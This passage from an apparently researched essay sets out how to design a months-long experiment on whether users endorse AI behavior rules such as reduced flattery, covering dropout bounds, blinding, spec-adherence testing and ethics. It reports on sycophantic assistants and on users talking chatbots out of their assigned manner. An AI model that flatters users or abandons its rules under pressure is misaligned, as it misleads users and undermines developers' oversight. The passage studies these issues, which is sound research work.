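Many participants would drop out over seven months, and those who dislike the rule would probably leave first. Suppose 200 of the switch group's 800 early supporters leave, and 540 of the 600 who answer the last survey still approve. The survival rate among those who stayed is 90 percent. If 140 of the 200 who left had turned against the rule and the other 60 still approved, the true rate is (540 + 60) / 800, or 75 percent.

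The researchers would not know what the leavers thought, but they could work out the most extreme possibilities:

lowest rate = 540 / 800 = 67.5 percent (everyone who left now objects)

highest rate = (540 + 200) / 800 = 92.5 percent (everyone who left still approves)

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* explains how to use these limits, known as Manski bounds, to compare groups. They require no assumptions about the people who left, but the distance between them equals the share who left, here 25 points. The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog warns that such bounds can be too wide to mean anything. Suppose 700 of the style-only group's 800 early supporters answer and 644 of them (92 percent) still approve. The group's survival rate could then be anywhere from 80.5 to 93 percent, and the difference from the switch group's rate could be anywhere from 12 points lower to 25.5 points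 higher.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2005) describes a method that gives a narrower range. The style-only group has 100 more answers than the switch group, so the researchers remove 100 answers from it. If all 100 come from people who approve, the approval rate is 544 out of 600, or 90.7 percent. If they come from all 56 people who object and 44 who approve, the rate is 100 percent. The gap between the groups is therefore between 0.7 and 10 points.

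This analysis assumes that the rule may drive people away but never persuades anyone to stay. Its answer applies only to people who would have stayed with or without the rule. It leaves out the people a company most needs to hear from, those who quit because of the rule.

To lose fewer people, the researchers should pay for completed surveys whether or not someone still uses the assistant, and keep contacting those who quit. Ibrahim and colleagues handled dropouts from their three-week trial with a standard method which assumes that, after accounting for the recorded data, whether people left was unrelated to the answers they would have given. This assumption is harder to believe over seven months.

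Some participants would also stay in the study but go back to their usual chatbot. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) explains that best and worst cases like those above then give a range only for the effect of being assigned to the rule, not for the effect of living under it. The researchers would need to track how much people used each assistant.

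### Hiding the groups and checking the assistant

Participants should not know which group they are in. Asking about three rules helps hide which one the researchers are studying. The style-only group also notices a change, so noticing one doesn't reveal a participant's group. The researchers should still ask participants to guess their group at the end, since blinding often fails. In the PRISM-X follow-up, 71 percent of participants felt able to tell the four anonymous chatbots apart.

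But people can hardly give a considered judgment of a rule if they don't know they have lived under it. In month 6, the researchers should ask for everyone's opinion, tell them which rule their assistant followed, and ask again. A woman who has missed her old assistant's compliments for four months may judge the rule differently once she knows it stopped them.

Repeated questions can also change people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little evidence of this in its national panel. The risk is greater here, because a question about flattery could make people notice it in their next conversation. To check, the researchers could recruit some extra people for each group and ask them nothing until month 6. If their overall support matched everyone else's, the earlier questions probably had little effect.

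The study would work only if the assistant follows the rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests for this. OpenAI gives a model 596 short prompts, each aimed at one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as following the rule. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, although GPT-4o is partly at a disadvantage because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained it. Outsiders can run similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using one AI model to write the test prompts and another to judge the answers.

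Guo and Wolfe use simple, everyday prompts, but a study lasting months would produce much messier conversations. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that tests can miss failures that appear only in extremely long sessions. The researchers should therefore also grade a sample of participants' real conversations every week. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with an AI judge. They also tested the models beforehand and asked participants how much their AI had validated or challenged them.

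People could become more guarded if they know that someone might read their conversations. To keep use natural, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked only at the end for permission to collect people's chats. That would be too late for weekly checks. A compromise would be to get permission at the start for automatic grading only, and ask at the end whether researchers may read any of the chats.

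Users can also talk an assistant out of a rule. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation. Models given their manner through written instructions moved about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while models whose internal activity had been adjusted moved less than a quarter of a point. Researchers running the proposed study would need a way to make the assistant keep to a rule for months, and a promise from the company not to update the model during that time.

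### Whether it is right to assign people to flattery

Experiments have found that people who talk to flattering AI become surer that they were right in a dispute and slightly less satisfied with their friends. Giving people such an assistant for six months is hard to justify if they wouldn't otherwise have used one, so the design uses about as much flattery as the chatbots people already have. An extremely flattering assistant would be a stronger test of the fourth view but would put people at more risk.

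Even so, the risk may not be small. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. When the warm chatbots also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

Their safeguards would be a good start. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and participants received educational material every week and a full explanation at the end. People used the button only for technical problems. But someone whose assistant always agrees with them may not notice any harm to report, so researchers running the new study should also check the surveys for warning signs and decide in advance what would make them stop. A pilot would also help. Akbulut and colleagues tested their relationship-advice chatbot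 on 119 people, found that it sometimes heightened users' emotions, and changed its instructions before the main study. Afterwards they told participants which version each had used and let them have their data deleted.

The consent form should say that some assistants may agree with people more than they should. This weakens the blinding a little, but people can't consent to a risk they haven't heard of.

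No group should get an assistant that helps people build bombs, so all the assistants would refuse dangerous requests and differ only on borderline questions, such as a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a drug.

### What a company could measure now

A company could run a simpler version with its own users the next time it changes a rule. Suppose it plans to make its assistant less flattering in March. In February, it could ask several thousand consenting users what they think of that rule and a few others it has no plans to change. It could then give the new behavior to a random half of them in March and to the rest in July, and ask everyone again in April and June. Companies already run A/B tests before a launch, so the extra work would be keeping the old version running longer and surveying the users.

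If support for the other rules fell as well, users might just be annoyed with the company. A third group that got only a change of style would provide better evidence, and would probably be easy to add for a company that already lets users choose their assistant's tone. Few customers would agree to a month without the assistant, but the company could survey people who stop using it for their own reasons.

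The company should also survey people who cancel, and publish the survival rate with its upper and lower bounds. Users who agree to take part probably like the product more than most, so even the lower bound could be too high for users as a whole. Since the company would have an interest in the answer, it should publish its questions and planned analysis before the change, and let outside researchers analyze the data.
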